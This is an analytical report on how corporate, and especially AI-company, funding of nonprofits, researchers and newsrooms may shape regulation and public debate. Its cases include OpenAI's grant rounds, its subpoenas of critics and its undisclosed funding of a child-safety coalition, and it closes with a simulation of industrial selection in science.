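Any one grantee rarely comments on the same rule as its donor, but a large company has many grantees. For about 10% of the average company's comments, a recent grantee also commented on the same rule. The companies together gave around $251 million a year to nonprofits that at some point commented on the same rule as they did, nearly half as much as they spent lobbying the same agencies. Much of that money probably had nothing to do with regulation, since the total includes every grant to, say, a hospital that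 once commented on the same Medicare rule as its donor.

**Similar wording.** To compare what companies and grantees wrote, Bertrand and colleagues turned each comment into a list of numbers, or vector, based on the words in it. They gave more weight to words that appear in few other comments. They then used a method called latent semantic analysis, which looks for words that tend to occur together, so that two comments can count as similar even if one refers to "mortgages" and the other to "home loans". The similarity of comments with vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

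$$\cos\theta=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

When a company and its recent grantee commented on the same rule, their comments were more similar, by 4.7% of a standard deviation, than would be expected from the rule and the two organisations involved. Comparing each pair with itself over time raised the estimate to 6.1% but made it much less precise, with a standard error of 3.5%, so it is significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. The effect is also small. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, it would move a typical pair of comments from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

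Two comments can use the same words and take opposite sides, so the researchers also scored how negative each comment was. Recent grantees were no further from their donors in tone than other nonprofits were, so the similar wording probably isn't a result of grantees opposing their donors in the same terms. But they were no closer in tone either, so the test provides no direct evidence that a gift leads a grantee to take the company's side.

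The last test compares a company's comment with the agency's published discussion of the final rule. The two were about 0.16 standard deviations more similar when a recent grantee of the company had also commented. In those cases, agencies that regularly name commenters also cited the company about 33% more often. The citation estimates are much smaller, and some are no longer significant, when the researchers include agencies that rarely name commenters.

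These comparisons control for the rule and for the company's usual success with agencies, but not for how much a company cares about a particular rule. A bank facing an expensive rule may at the same time write a better comment, send executives to meet officials and encourage its grantees to speak up. Controlling for what companies spent on lobbying the agency barely changed the estimates, but this control is crude because companies don't report their lobbying spending for each rule. Similar wording is also a measure of attention and not necessarily of agreement, since an agency may discuss a company's argument at length in order to reject it.

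### Bought positions or funded allies

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for these patterns. Nonprofits may change their comments in exchange for money, or companies may give to nonprofits that already agree with them and could use help making their case.

The Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to the professional body of US pediatric dentists, reportedly without conditions. The dentists had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift they began to call the scientific evidence "unclear". It is hard to tell whether the gift influenced this change.

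The most obvious possible explanation is that the money bought the new wording. Another is that the dentists' leaders came to doubt the evidence first, and Coca-Cola noticed and decided to support them. Or the gift might have put the company's scientists in regular contact with the dentists, and the scientists persuaded them. The gift would then still have influenced the dentists' position, even without any bargain.

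A firm-grantee fixed effect extends the before-and-after comparison used for the dentists to thousands of donor-grantee pairs. It rules out the possibility that donor and grantee had always agreed, but not that the grantee's view changed first and attracted the gift. The year of the gift doesn't show which came first, because a company that notices a group's view shifting in its favor may well give before the group comments. Drafts or minutes from before the gift would be better evidence. It would also help to know what dental associations without soft-drink money were saying. If they became less certain at the same time, new research would be a more likely cause than the donation.

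Bertrand and colleagues doubt that companies could time their gifts so precisely. The added similarity appears, though again significant only at the 10% level, when they compare companies in the same industry and nonprofits of the same type that comment to the same agency. If companies were only funding allies, they would have to find nonprofits that agreed with them unusually closely on one rule and pay them just beforehand. That may be plausible, since the researchers note that large companies employ specialists who follow agencies daily and mobilise allies before a rule comes out.

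Influence can also run from the grantee to the donor. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which campaigns for better access to credit for minority communities. The next year both warned that a proposed mortgage rule would shut out some borrowers, though Greenlining blamed a 20% down payment requirement and the bank blamed a different provision. Greenlining told Chicago Booth that funding has never influenced its positions, and that it sees similarities between banks' comments and its own recommendations as a sign that its advocacy is working. A similarity score can't show whether the donor influenced the grantee or the grantee influenced the donor.

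Some documents provide more direct evidence of bought support. In Florida, a branch of the civil rights group NAACP filed comments with the state's utility regulator, copied word for word from lobbying materials by the power company Florida Power and Light. The company had given the branch $225,000, and the branch's director later said it had been clear that the money depended on supporting the utilities. In Ohio, several grantees submitted written testimony in favour of a utility bailout, and the files' metadata showed that the utility's lobbyist had created them.

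Save the Children campaigned for soda taxes in several parts of the US but stopped in 2010, the year after it received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show why the charity stopped. There is much clearer evidence of Coca-Cola's role at the Global Energy Balance Network, an anti-obesity group that emphasised exercise over diet. Around the time Coca-Cola gave the group $1.5 million, a company executive edited its mission statement and advised on its choice of leaders, according to emails that the Associated Press obtained. These cases show that companies sometimes shape what grantees say, but we can't tell from them how often this happens, because journalists and campaigners went looking for the worst examples.

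A company's grants can mislead regulators even when they go to nonprofits that already agree with it. Suppose 20 nonprofits have honest views about a proposed rule, with 12 in favour and 8 against, but only a quarter of each side can afford to write a detailed comment. The agency receives three comments in favour and two against, which reflects the true balance. If a company that dislikes the rule pays for all eight opponents to comment, the agency receives three in favour and eight against. Nobody has lied or changed their mind, but an official who doesn't know about the grants will conclude that most nonprofits oppose the rule.

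Raymond Fisman, one of the study's economists, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that this can happen to "an entirely well-meaning regulator". The official mistakenly assumes that a group's decision to comment reflects only how strongly the group feels. A grant may also help the agency by bringing out expertise it would otherwise have missed. Officials who knew about the money could use that expertise and still take into account how it reached them.

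Some companies understand the value of staying out of sight. In 2010 an executive at Monsanto, which made the weedkiller Roundup, wrote an email about paying for outside advocacy. The executive said the key would be "keeping Monsanto in the background" so that the information stayed credible. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, told Chicago Booth that the company's dealings with regulators over Roundup's main ingredient had been professional and based on science.

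### Company directors on charity boards

A company can also be connected to a charity through a director who sits on both boards. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), by Changhyun Ahn, Joel Houston and Sehoon Kim, found a link between these shared directors and lobbying, which remains when companies that donate to the charity are left out. The paper does not cover comments on rules.

A study of charities' lobbying combined their tax returns, a database of company directors' outside positions and federal lobbying reports for 1999 to 2017. The sample has more than 400 charities and 1,000 companies, according to the University of Florida's *Charities spend big to defend their board’s corporate agendas, new study reveals*. The sample includes only charities that already lobbied, which are much larger than those that never do.

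INFORMS's *New Study Reveals Corporate Directors on Charity Boards Drive Pro-Corporate Lobbying* (2025) reports that charities spent 12–14% more on lobbying on a company's issues when they shared a director with it. The researchers measured this spending for each pair of a company and a charity. Some versions leave out taxes, the federal budget and immigration, on which almost everyone lobbies.

The University of Florida also reports that charities with company directors spend an average of $130,000 a year on lobbying for connected companies. This is the total, not the amount the connection adds. If sharing a director raised the spending by 14%, it would account for only about $16,000 of that total, and the charities would have spent the rest anyway on issues that matter to both sides.

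**When directors leave.** Companies and charities may share directors because they already have similar interests. To test this, *Internet Appendix for “Hidden in Plain Sight”* compares lobbying in the three years before and after a shared director left with lobbying by similar pairs that did not lose a connection. The charity's lobbying on the company's issues fell when the director left the charity, but did not change significantly when the director left only the company. It also did not change significantly when the director left both, although those estimates are imprecise.

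This suggests that the director's presence at the charity matters, but it is weaker evidence that the director was serving the company. If a director's duty to a bank caused the charity to lobby on banking, that lobbying should fall when the director leaves the bank's board and the duty ends. It doesn't fall, but the director may still own the bank's shares or have friends there, or may simply know and care about banking.

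A 2020 draft of *Hidden in Plain Sight* gives an example that is weak evidence that charities lobby for companies with ties to their boards. Earl Graves Sr. sat on the boards of American Airlines' parent company and the American Museum of Natural History. The museum was one of the top lobbying clients on aerospace in 2004 and stopped lobbying on it after Graves left the airline's board. But Graves stayed on the museum's board, and departures of that kind had no detectable effect on average. Lobbying reports also have a separate category for airlines, and a museum with a planetarium has its own reasons to care about space policy.

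The researchers also found that companies won more contracts from agencies that their connected charities had lobbied. The result holds when the researchers control for the company's own lobbying of the agency and for year-to-year changes at each agency. However, it appears only among companies with low scores for environmental, social and governance performance. The difference may arise because charities lend credibility, which is most useful to companies with poor reputations, or it could be a chance result of splitting the sample. The study doesn't show that any particular contract depended on a charity's lobbying.

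Kim told the University of Florida that companies don't always have to push charities to support them before regulators, because charities "stand to gain something" from helping. A well-connected director can introduce a charity to other donors, so the charity's managers have a reason to keep that director happy even if nobody asks them to.

### How far this applies to AI policy

Neither study reports separate results for AI companies, and much of the argument over AI policy takes place in state legislatures, courts, standards bodies and foreign governments. The 76% figure describes federal rulemaking and shouldn't be applied to these settings. The underlying problem probably exists there too, because legislators and judges also listen to groups they believe are independent. The Florida comments, for example, went to a state regulator, and a New York judge who struck down the city's limit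 on large sugary drinks cited briefs from two nonprofits that had received money from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo.

Influence would be harder to measure in settings such as a private meeting with a state senator, which may leave no record, than in federal rulemaking, where each side files a dated comment and the agency responds in writing.

The method also depends on knowing who received money. Bertrand and colleagues could not observe companies' direct gifts, which is how Google, Microsoft and Meta do much of their giving. The OpenAI Foundation does list its grants, but its 2025 community round is unlikely to yield many co-comments. Of the roughly 213,000 recipients of corporate foundation money in the 2021 study, only about 5% commented on any federal rule in 14 years. At that rate, about 11 of the 208 groups in OpenAI's round would comment over a similar period.

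Comments on AI are more likely to come from policy and research organisations. In the 2021 study, these groups commented more often than other nonprofits, but a donation seemed to have less effect on whether they commented. The difference in effect was marginally significant at best. This finding is mildly reassuring about AI safety groups, which often have firm views before any company funds them, but it covers only whether groups comment, not what they leave out.

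Bertrand and colleagues found stronger effects in industries dominated by a few companies, while Ahn and colleagues found them in more competitive ones. The leading AI companies are few in number and compete fiercely, so the two findings have opposite implications for them. The president's party may also matter, since companies used co-comments less under Republican presidents and agencies seemed to respond to them less.

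The research on shared directors is relevant to the OpenAI Foundation, a public charity whose board is nearly the same as the company's. But the charities in that research were separate organisations that a company might win over. The foundation controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it, so it would have an interest in the company's success even if they shared no directors.

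## AI company money in civil society, advocacy and journalism

The studies of corporate foundations cover thousands of grants but contain little about AI companies. The evidence on AI companies consists of individual cases, mostly about OpenAI. OpenAI's foundation announces its grants, and reporters have followed the company's politics closely, so both its good deeds and its embarrassments are easier to find than those of other companies.

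### Community grants

In spring 2025, while still working out its restructuring, OpenAI asked a commission of current and former nonprofit leaders how to use its charitable assets. The members included Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, and the labour organiser Dolores Huerta. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, they recommended a $50 million community fund, more transparency and a clearer separation between OpenAI's charitable mission and its commercial aims. The advice was not binding, and the commission then disbanded. In July OpenAI promised the $50 million, which became the People-First AI Fund. The promise came at a useful time for the company, three months before the attorneys general accepted the restructuring, but the charity also had good reason to give more than it had in 2024.

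More than 3,000 nonprofits applied for the first round of OpenAI's grants. Outside advisers reviewed the applications and the board made the final choices, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). The 208 winners were about 7% of the applicants and received an average of about $195,000. Only groups with annual budgets between $500,000 and $10 million could apply, so an average grant equaled 2% to 39% of a recipient's budget. OpenAI said it would award another $9.5 million on the board's own recommendations.

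OpenAI let recipients spend the money however they liked, but it had asked applicants to propose projects on AI literacy, civic life or economic opportunity. The Three Rivers Young People's Orchestras in Pittsburgh, which won $90,000, proposed to look into two apps, one of which would bookmark rehearsal recordings when the conductor gave a cue. The application also mentioned that the orchestras' staff already used ChatGPT. The orchestras don't have to build the apps, but they wrote an application about AI when they might otherwise have asked for new instruments.

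The second round, in October 2026, gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C., an average of about $307,000 each. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes these grants too as unrestricted, and as "product-agnostic", meaning grantees may use any company's tools or none. One recipient, JustFix, is exploring AI tools that help New York renters understand their rent records and deal with eviction. Another, the Rural Opportunity Institute, had already used AI in back-office work that helped partner schools double their Medicaid revenue. Such work could plausibly benefit the public. The foundation favours charities that are curious about using AI, though it does not appear to be buying customers for ChatGPT. A tenants' group that mainly wanted to campaign against landlords' algorithms could lawfully spend an unrestricted grant on that, but would probably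 not think the fund was meant for such campaigns.

The usual worry about such grants is that recipients will stop criticising the donor without being asked to. PICO California, a network of faith and community organisers, was already a critic when it won $450,000 in the 2025 round, more than twice the average grant. It belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations that campaigned over the restructuring and now presses the foundation to become more independent of the company. PICO's director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told the Chronicle that the grant carried no limits on advocacy beyond those that apply to all charities. He said PICO planned to stay active in the coalition and keep urging the foundation to give more.

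This is decent evidence that the board did not exclude critics. It is weaker evidence about whether grants keep recipients quiet, because McKellar was describing a plan only weeks after the award. A call for more grants is also one of the easier criticisms for OpenAI to accept, since it doesn't challenge the company's ties to the foundation. The pressure may be greatest on groups that are unlikely to be interviewed. About 2,800 applicants received no grant in 2025, and any that hoped to win one later had a reason to be careful about what they said.

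Between the rounds, the foundation also replaced its "civic life" priority, a natural fit for a network of organisers, with community support services, arts and culture, and local journalism. It says it drew on feedback from communities, and there is no sign that it meant to avoid advocacy groups, but fewer of them will fit the new priorities.

The foundation could help outsiders find out whether its grants discourage criticism of OpenAI. If its advisers scored the applications, a researcher could compare how often groups just above and just below the funding cut-off later criticised the company. The two sets should differ in little except the money, so a gap would be good evidence that the grants had an effect.

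OpenAI also subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including the San Francisco Foundation, a member of the coalition. It demanded internal communications about their organising and funding, and looked for ties to Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor who was suing to challenge the restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas on social media in October 2025, after a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode described receiving one. Kwon wrote that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position and had not fully disclosed its funding, which raised legitimate questions about who was behind it. Encode denied that Musk had funded it. Its lawyer also objected that OpenAI had asked for communications about a California AI safety bill, which had no obvious connection to the lawsuit.

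Kwon's explanation is more convincing for Encode, which had chosen to enter the case, than for groups that had only campaigned against the restructuring. If Musk had secretly paid for that campaign, OpenAI would have had a fair reason to want to know. But answering a subpoena is expensive for a small charity and can expose its donors, so it may discourage criticism even if the company only wanted evidence. Advocates told the Chronicle they saw the subpoenas as intimidation, and Ross, who had served on OpenAI's commission, called them "distressing". By the end of 2025, nonprofits deciding whether to speak up about OpenAI knew that the company had subpoenaed some critics and that its foundation had given $450,000 to another.

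### Policy research grants

Governments may respond to AI by taxing it or by strengthening protections for workers, so AI companies have an interest in economic research. Anthropic opened its Economic Futures Program in June 2025 with grants of up to $50,000 for empirical work on how AI affects jobs and the economy. In April 2026 OpenAI published ideas for economic policy and offered grants of up to $100,000, plus up to $1 million in computing credits, for research that built on those and related ideas.

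In both programmes the company chooses among researchers who may later influence rules that apply to it. An economist can use Anthropic's money to measure job losses and report whatever number results, while OpenAI's offer starts from its own proposals. Someone who thinks those proposals are wrong could still apply with a related idea, but would have less reason to do so.

To test whether such grants change grantees' positions, a researcher would have to compare their policy recommendations with the company's before and after the grant, and do the same for similar economists who received none. A person would have to read the papers, because the word-matching method that Bertrand and colleagues used on regulatory comments can't distinguish support from opposition.

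Google names the think tanks and advocacy groups that get its most substantial US policy contributions, but does not publish the amounts. The best-known dispute over its money dates from 2017, when Barry Lynn, who ran an antitrust programme at the think tank New America, praised a European fine against Google in a statement. New America soon parted with Lynn's whole team, which continued its work as an independent institute. The New York Times reported that New America had received a total of more than $21 million from Google, its parent company's chairman Eric Schmidt and Schmidt's family foundation, and that Schmidt had expressed displeasure at the statement. New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, said the problem was Lynn's conduct towards colleagues, and Google denied that Schmidt had threatened to cut off funding. Both accounts could be true and the money could still have influenced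 the decision, because a think tank's president can know what a major donor dislikes without being threatened.

Donors who worry about AI have also paid for policy expertise, including in Congress. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, cites a 2023 Politico report on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which funded fellows working on AI in Democratic senators' offices. Politico described Horizon as "effectively created" by Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which manages the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The fellowships give Senate offices staff who understand the technology. But an office with only one AI specialist is likely to rely heavily on that person's view of which risks matter, and the donor helped decide who was available. Coefficient Giving also has ties to Anthropic, so its grants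 are hard to classify as money from either AI companies or their critics.

OpenAI pays for some research on harms that families blame on its product. In December 2025, its for-profit side offered $2 million for studies of AI and mental health, when several lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or fed their delusions. Scientists writing for UC Riverside (2025) agreed that society urgently needed the research but called the programme "grantwashing", partly because the grants were so small. Other critics told the Chronicle that it could give researchers conflicts of interest and forestall independent work on the largest risks. These complaints conflict somewhat, because a grant too small to support good science is probably also too small to make a researcher dependent on OpenAI, unless there is hardly any other money for the subject.

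The company's next offer had better protections. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, published in November 2026, commits $2 million to an international research network. The research teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive results, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). OpenAI still chose the broad purpose, which is to develop tools that measure AI's risks and opportunities for children. That choice seems fairly safe for the public, since a good measure of harm is as useful to a regulator or a plaintiff as to the company.

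In July 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed $23 million to a new academy run by the American Federation of Teachers to train teachers to use AI. OpenAI's share was $10 million over five years, including $2 million of in-kind support. The union gets training for its members and a say in how AI enters classrooms. The companies get a working relationship with an organisation that legislators listen to on schools and children. Researchers could test whether the money influenced the union by checking if its positions on classroom chatbots or student data moved closer to its donors' after 2025 than those of teachers' unions that took no such money.

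### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

OpenAI funded the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which is a PAC, so the money was political spending. OpenAI could not deduct it as a charitable gift, and none of it counts towards the foundation's grants. The campaign is still relevant to philanthropy because the coalition sought endorsements from charities, which legislators trust more than OpenAI on child safety.

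In January 2024 Common Sense Media, a large children's advocacy group best known for its ratings of films and apps, announced a partnership with OpenAI on AI guidelines and educational materials for families (Common Sense Media, 2024). They then fell out over regulation. In 2025 the group co-sponsored a California bill on children's use of chatbots, which OpenAI's lobbyists opposed and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October.

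Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, decided to take the issue to voters instead, with a ballot measure called the California Kids AI Safety Act. It would have kept certain AI products away from children, required schools to ban internet-connected devices during lessons, and allowed individuals as well as the state to seek damages, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025). In December OpenAI announced a competing measure, the AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act. KFI AM 640's *OpenAI Proposes AI Safety Ballot Measure in California* (2025) describes it as building on a law Newsom had already signed, which requires companies to tell users when they are talking to a chatbot.

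On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media dropped their separate California ballot measures and announced a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) listed its main provisions: age checks, parental controls, independent safety audits, a ban on advertising aimed at children, and safeguards against self-harm content and emotional manipulation. CalMatters (2026) reported that the joint measure left out the phone ban and a ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. It also replaced individuals' right to sue with enforcement by the state attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). That was probably the most valuable change for OpenAI, which was already facing lawsuits over teenagers' suicides.

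OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the measure, more than three times the roughly $3 million it had spent on lobbying in 2025. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, explained the company's reasons to reporters. He said that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that building trust was "incredibly important for the societal license to be able to operate", according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. His statement is direct evidence that the company was seeking legitimacy, a motive outsiders usually have to infer.

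Steyer said that Common Sense Media had written the measure and welcomed OpenAI's support, and that two competing measures would have confused voters. The argument is a serious one because if two conflicting measures pass in California, the one with more votes prevails where they clash. A well-funded rival could therefore have overridden much of Common Sense Media's measure even if both passed. Steyer gave up some provisions and gained a campaign budget. Whether that was a good trade depends on how likely the stronger measure was to pass, which is hard to judge after the fact.

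Many other advocates opposed OpenAI's ballot measure. In March EPIC (2026), a privacy group with its own model chatbot bill, said it had joined child safety and civil society organisations in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure. They argued that its protections were too narrow, that it limited families' ability to sue, and that a company should not write the rules for harms it was accused of causing. One critic told LAist that the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to change the measure once voters approved it, which would make it hard to respond to new dangers.

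The San Francisco Standard first reported the coalition's funding in April. Some child safety groups said nobody had told them OpenAI was behind it. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026) gives the most detailed summary of the Standard's report, but it is an opinionated post on the blog of a company that sells privacy software. According to the post, three OpenAI lawyers formed the PAC on 8 January, the day before the deal became public. In February, the PAC's consultants emailed child safety groups about an initiative "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the small print of an attached flyer, where the law required it.

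The ballot campaign then stalled, and OpenAI and Common Sense Media turned to the legislature. In March the consultants asked groups to endorse broad principles on AI and child safety, this time in emails that did not mention OpenAI. The coalition launched publicly on 17 March with 14 member organisations and a website that did not name its funder. Two members resigned when they learned that OpenAI was paying for everything, and a third member learned of the funding from the Standard's reporter. An unnamed nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo's request for comment.

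Some groups discovered OpenAI's role before joining, including the children's advocacy group Fairplay, whose head, Josh Golin, declined to take part. Golin wanted parents, advocates and public health professionals to decide how to regulate AI, according to Wilkins in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*. That headline is misleading because the groups reportedly complained of having lent their names to OpenAI's campaign, not of having unknowingly taken its money. The principles were uncontroversial enough that some groups might have signed them anyway. But a legislator who saw 14 organisations on the coalition's website would have taken them for 14 independent judgements, when at least three had not known whose campaign they were joining.

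Some local news coverage made the same mistake. OpenAI's lawyers had set up the coalition, but NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces" with it, as quoted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*.

Gizmodo and Zukas point out that Sam Altman also has a leading role in a company that sells age verification, and a mandate could create demand for its product. Neither offers evidence that this influenced the measure. A simpler reason for OpenAI to accept age checks is that it already estimates users' ages with its own system.

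On 31 August OpenAI endorsed Senate Bill 1119, whose requirements included age checks, audits and parental controls. O'Leary (2026) wrote in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* that the bill built on measures OpenAI had supported, including its work on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. In September Newsom signed Adam's Law, apparently the same bill. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. It makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including self-harm content and sexually explicit material.

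The coalition may have had little to do with this result. Legislative offices named as collaborators in its emails told the Standard that they had not discussed any bill with it. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's executives negotiated directly with the bill's authors, as did Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon. An OpenAI spokesperson described the other companies as "equally involved". Anthropic successfully argued that the law should not cover it because it doesn't allow users under 18. Large AI companies can evidently negotiate with California legislators without a front organisation.

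The ballot measure itself could have mattered more, because sponsors in California can withdraw a measure before it qualifies, which gives legislators a reason to negotiate even if the measure is unpopular. But legislators had passed one chatbot bill before the veto, and Raine's death had kept up the pressure for another. The coalition's campaign seems to have lost OpenAI some of the trust that Lehane had hoped to build, but the campaign's effect on the law is unclear.

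Common Sense Media continued to publicize the risks of AI after its deal with OpenAI. In October 2026 it held a summit on AI and children where speakers including Chelsea Clinton and the former surgeon general Vivek Murthy discussed the technology's dangers and possible safeguards (Luscombe, 2026, *'Social Media on Steroids.' Advocates for Children Call for Guardrails Around AI*). The summit doesn't settle whether the group now treats OpenAI more gently than other companies. Comparing its product ratings before and after the deal would be more informative.

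### Journalism

Local journalism was one of the People-First AI Fund's three priorities in 2026. Some of the money went directly to newsrooms such as Honolulu Civil Beat, which uses AI to make the Hawaii legislature's records easier to search. Some went to groups that support other outlets, including the American Journalism Project and the Colorado News Collaborative, which connects 200 local news organisations. Funding through an intermediary makes OpenAI's relationship with any one editor less direct, but it also makes the money harder for readers to trace.

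In October 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft offered up to $10 million, half of it in software and computing credits, through the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, the nonprofit that owns The Philadelphia Inquirer. The first five newsrooms, including the Inquirer, each received money to employ an AI specialist for two years to build tools for tasks such as searching archives and selling advertising. The specialists don't report on AI companies, so the programme gives the donors no direct way to influence a story. Dependence on the donors is a more realistic concern, because a newsroom that builds its archive search on free credits will eventually have to pay for the service, rebuild it elsewhere or ask for more credits.

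The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism funds reporting directly. It places early-career journalists in newsrooms for several months to write about AI, and has supported work at Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times. Its donors include organisations worried about AI, such as Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Tarbell says that it keeps a strict firewall between its funding and its fellows' work and never directs coverage. People familiar with the arrangements at three news organisations told Tani that the fellows answer to the newsrooms' editors.

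In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News broke the story that OpenAI had subpoenaed its critics. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, rather than about the reporting itself, since the story mentioned the Future of Life Institute. NBC then added a disclosure. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, said it was telling that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings.

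OpenAI had a point about the disclosure, because NBC should have told readers from the start that a group in the story helped to pay the reporter. Crosson also had a point about the findings, because that connection does not make the story wrong. A large company's subpoenas to charities would have been news whoever paid the reporter. Tani credits Tarbell fellows with some stories that were positive about AI and others that criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic, which counts against a simple bias towards one company. The donors are more likely to influence how many reporters cover AI and which topics those reporters know well. If Tarbell pays for a newsroom's only AI reporter, the newsroom may cover AI risk in depth but have nobody to write about AI in local hospitals.

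The same standard applies to newsrooms that take OpenAI's money. If Honolulu Civil Beat reports on a Hawaii bill to regulate chatbots, its readers should know about the grant, even if the grant helps fund a tool unrelated to the story. For either donor, the best evidence of steering would come from comparing coverage. A researcher could compare Tarbell fellows' stories about OpenAI with those of colleagues at the same outlets, and compare newsrooms' stories about the company from before and after they took its money. Both comparisons would include stories that editors rejected as well as those they published.

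It is hard to find anyone in journalism who has no stake in the question. A leading thinker on media ethics declined to comment to Tani on the Tarbell arrangement because of ties to one of the organisations involved. Semafor, which published Tani's article, had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's editors disclosed that its report on OpenAI's 2025 grants came out of a journalism partnership that the Lilly Endowment, a large private foundation, helps to fund.

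## How selective funding shifts a research field without changing anyone's mind

A company can shift a research field without changing anyone's views if it funds only researchers whose methods or views already suit it. Researchers with more money tend to publish more, train more students and win more of the influential posts. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, call this process industrial selection. Checking whether grantees change their views after taking a company's money can miss this important kind of influence.

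### Heart drugs and simulated scientists

Their main example is a class of drugs for arrhythmia, or irregular heartbeat. Most heart attacks followed an arrhythmia, so doctors hoped that suppressing arrhythmias would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the drugs could also make arrhythmias worse. Lown's group judged the drugs by whether patients died, which is expensive and takes years to measure. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, checked whether a drug made the heartbeat more regular, which takes days or weeks.

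Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. Morganroth published many papers, chaired an industry conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate such drugs, and became very influential. The heartbeat measure slowly became the default, even among researchers without industry money. Then in 1989 a randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had killed at least tens of thousands of people.

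Morganroth had recommended the same methods before working with the companies, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Still, the money could have swayed people without their noticing. To exclude that possibility, Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which funding has no effect on what a scientist believes. It works like this:

1. Twenty scientists choose between giving patients no drug, which succeeds 50% of the time, and giving a drug that succeeds 45% of the time. They don't know these rates. Each scientist runs 50 to 100 trials a round of whichever option currently seems better to them.
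2. The scientists measure success in slightly different ways, so one might record a 52% success rate for the drug and another 41%. These personal rates come from a bell curve centred on the true rate.
3. After each round, they update their beliefs using their own results and those of colleagues in their network.
4. The company funds every scientist whose method gives the drug a success rate above a threshold, such as 48%. The money pays for extra trials and does nothing else.
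5. Occasionally a scientist leaves and a newcomer arrives, who copies the methods of an existing scientist. The chance of copying scientist *k* depends on *k*'s output, *E*:

$$P(\text{copy } k)=\frac{E_k}{\sum_n E_n}$$

The more the scientists' methods varied, the less often the community settled on the better option. Company money reduced that rate further, and larger amounts reduced it more. If everyone used the same method, the money had no effect because the company had nobody to favour.

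The field's conclusion shifts because funded scientists produce more data, which their colleagues accept at face value, and because they pass on their methods to more newcomers. For example, if a typical scientist runs 75 trials a round and the company pays for one scientist to run another 100, newcomers are 2.3 times as likely to copy that scientist as they are to copy an unfunded colleague.

The simulation shows that honest scientists can reach a biased consensus, but it can't show how often this happens. Even without company money, the simulated communities often chose the worse option when their methods varied a lot. Real scientists also argue about each other's methods, which the simulated ones never do. In the heart drug case, a trial that counted deaths corrected the field after about ten years.

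### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 researchers study how a chatbot affects teenagers. Half study the product's design, such as features that encourage long sessions, and half study its users, such as which teenagers are most likely to overuse it. Each researcher publishes one paper a year until a donor's funding doubles the output of those who study users. Universities then replace all 100 researchers, hiring in proportion to each topic's share of papers, and the donor keeps funding research on users.

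| Cohort | Researchers studying users | Papers on users | Papers on design | Users' share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Second | 67 | 133 | 33 | 80% |
| Third | 80 | 160 | 20 | 89% |

The odds that a paper is about users instead of design double each round, from 2 to 1, to 4 to 1, to 8 to 1. In general, if *s* is the share of papers on the funded topic and the money multiplies its researchers' output by *m*, then

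$$\frac{s_{t+1}}{1-s_{t+1}}=m\,\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}$$

Even a 10% boost would double the odds in a little over seven rounds.

Nobody in this example changes topic, and the first cohort of design researchers publishes as much as it would have without the donor. Research on design shrinks later because the number of posts is fixed and universities hire by counting papers. If the donor paid for new posts instead, research on users could grow without displacing anyone. Real fields change more slowly because most researchers stay from one round to the next. If only a fifth left each round, those studying users would hold 53% of the posts after the first round rather than 67%.

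A public agency can stop the drift by funding the design researchers so that their output doubles too. If it waits until 80% of researchers study users, matching the donor would only keep the share at 80%, and restoring the balance would take a bigger boost than the donor's.

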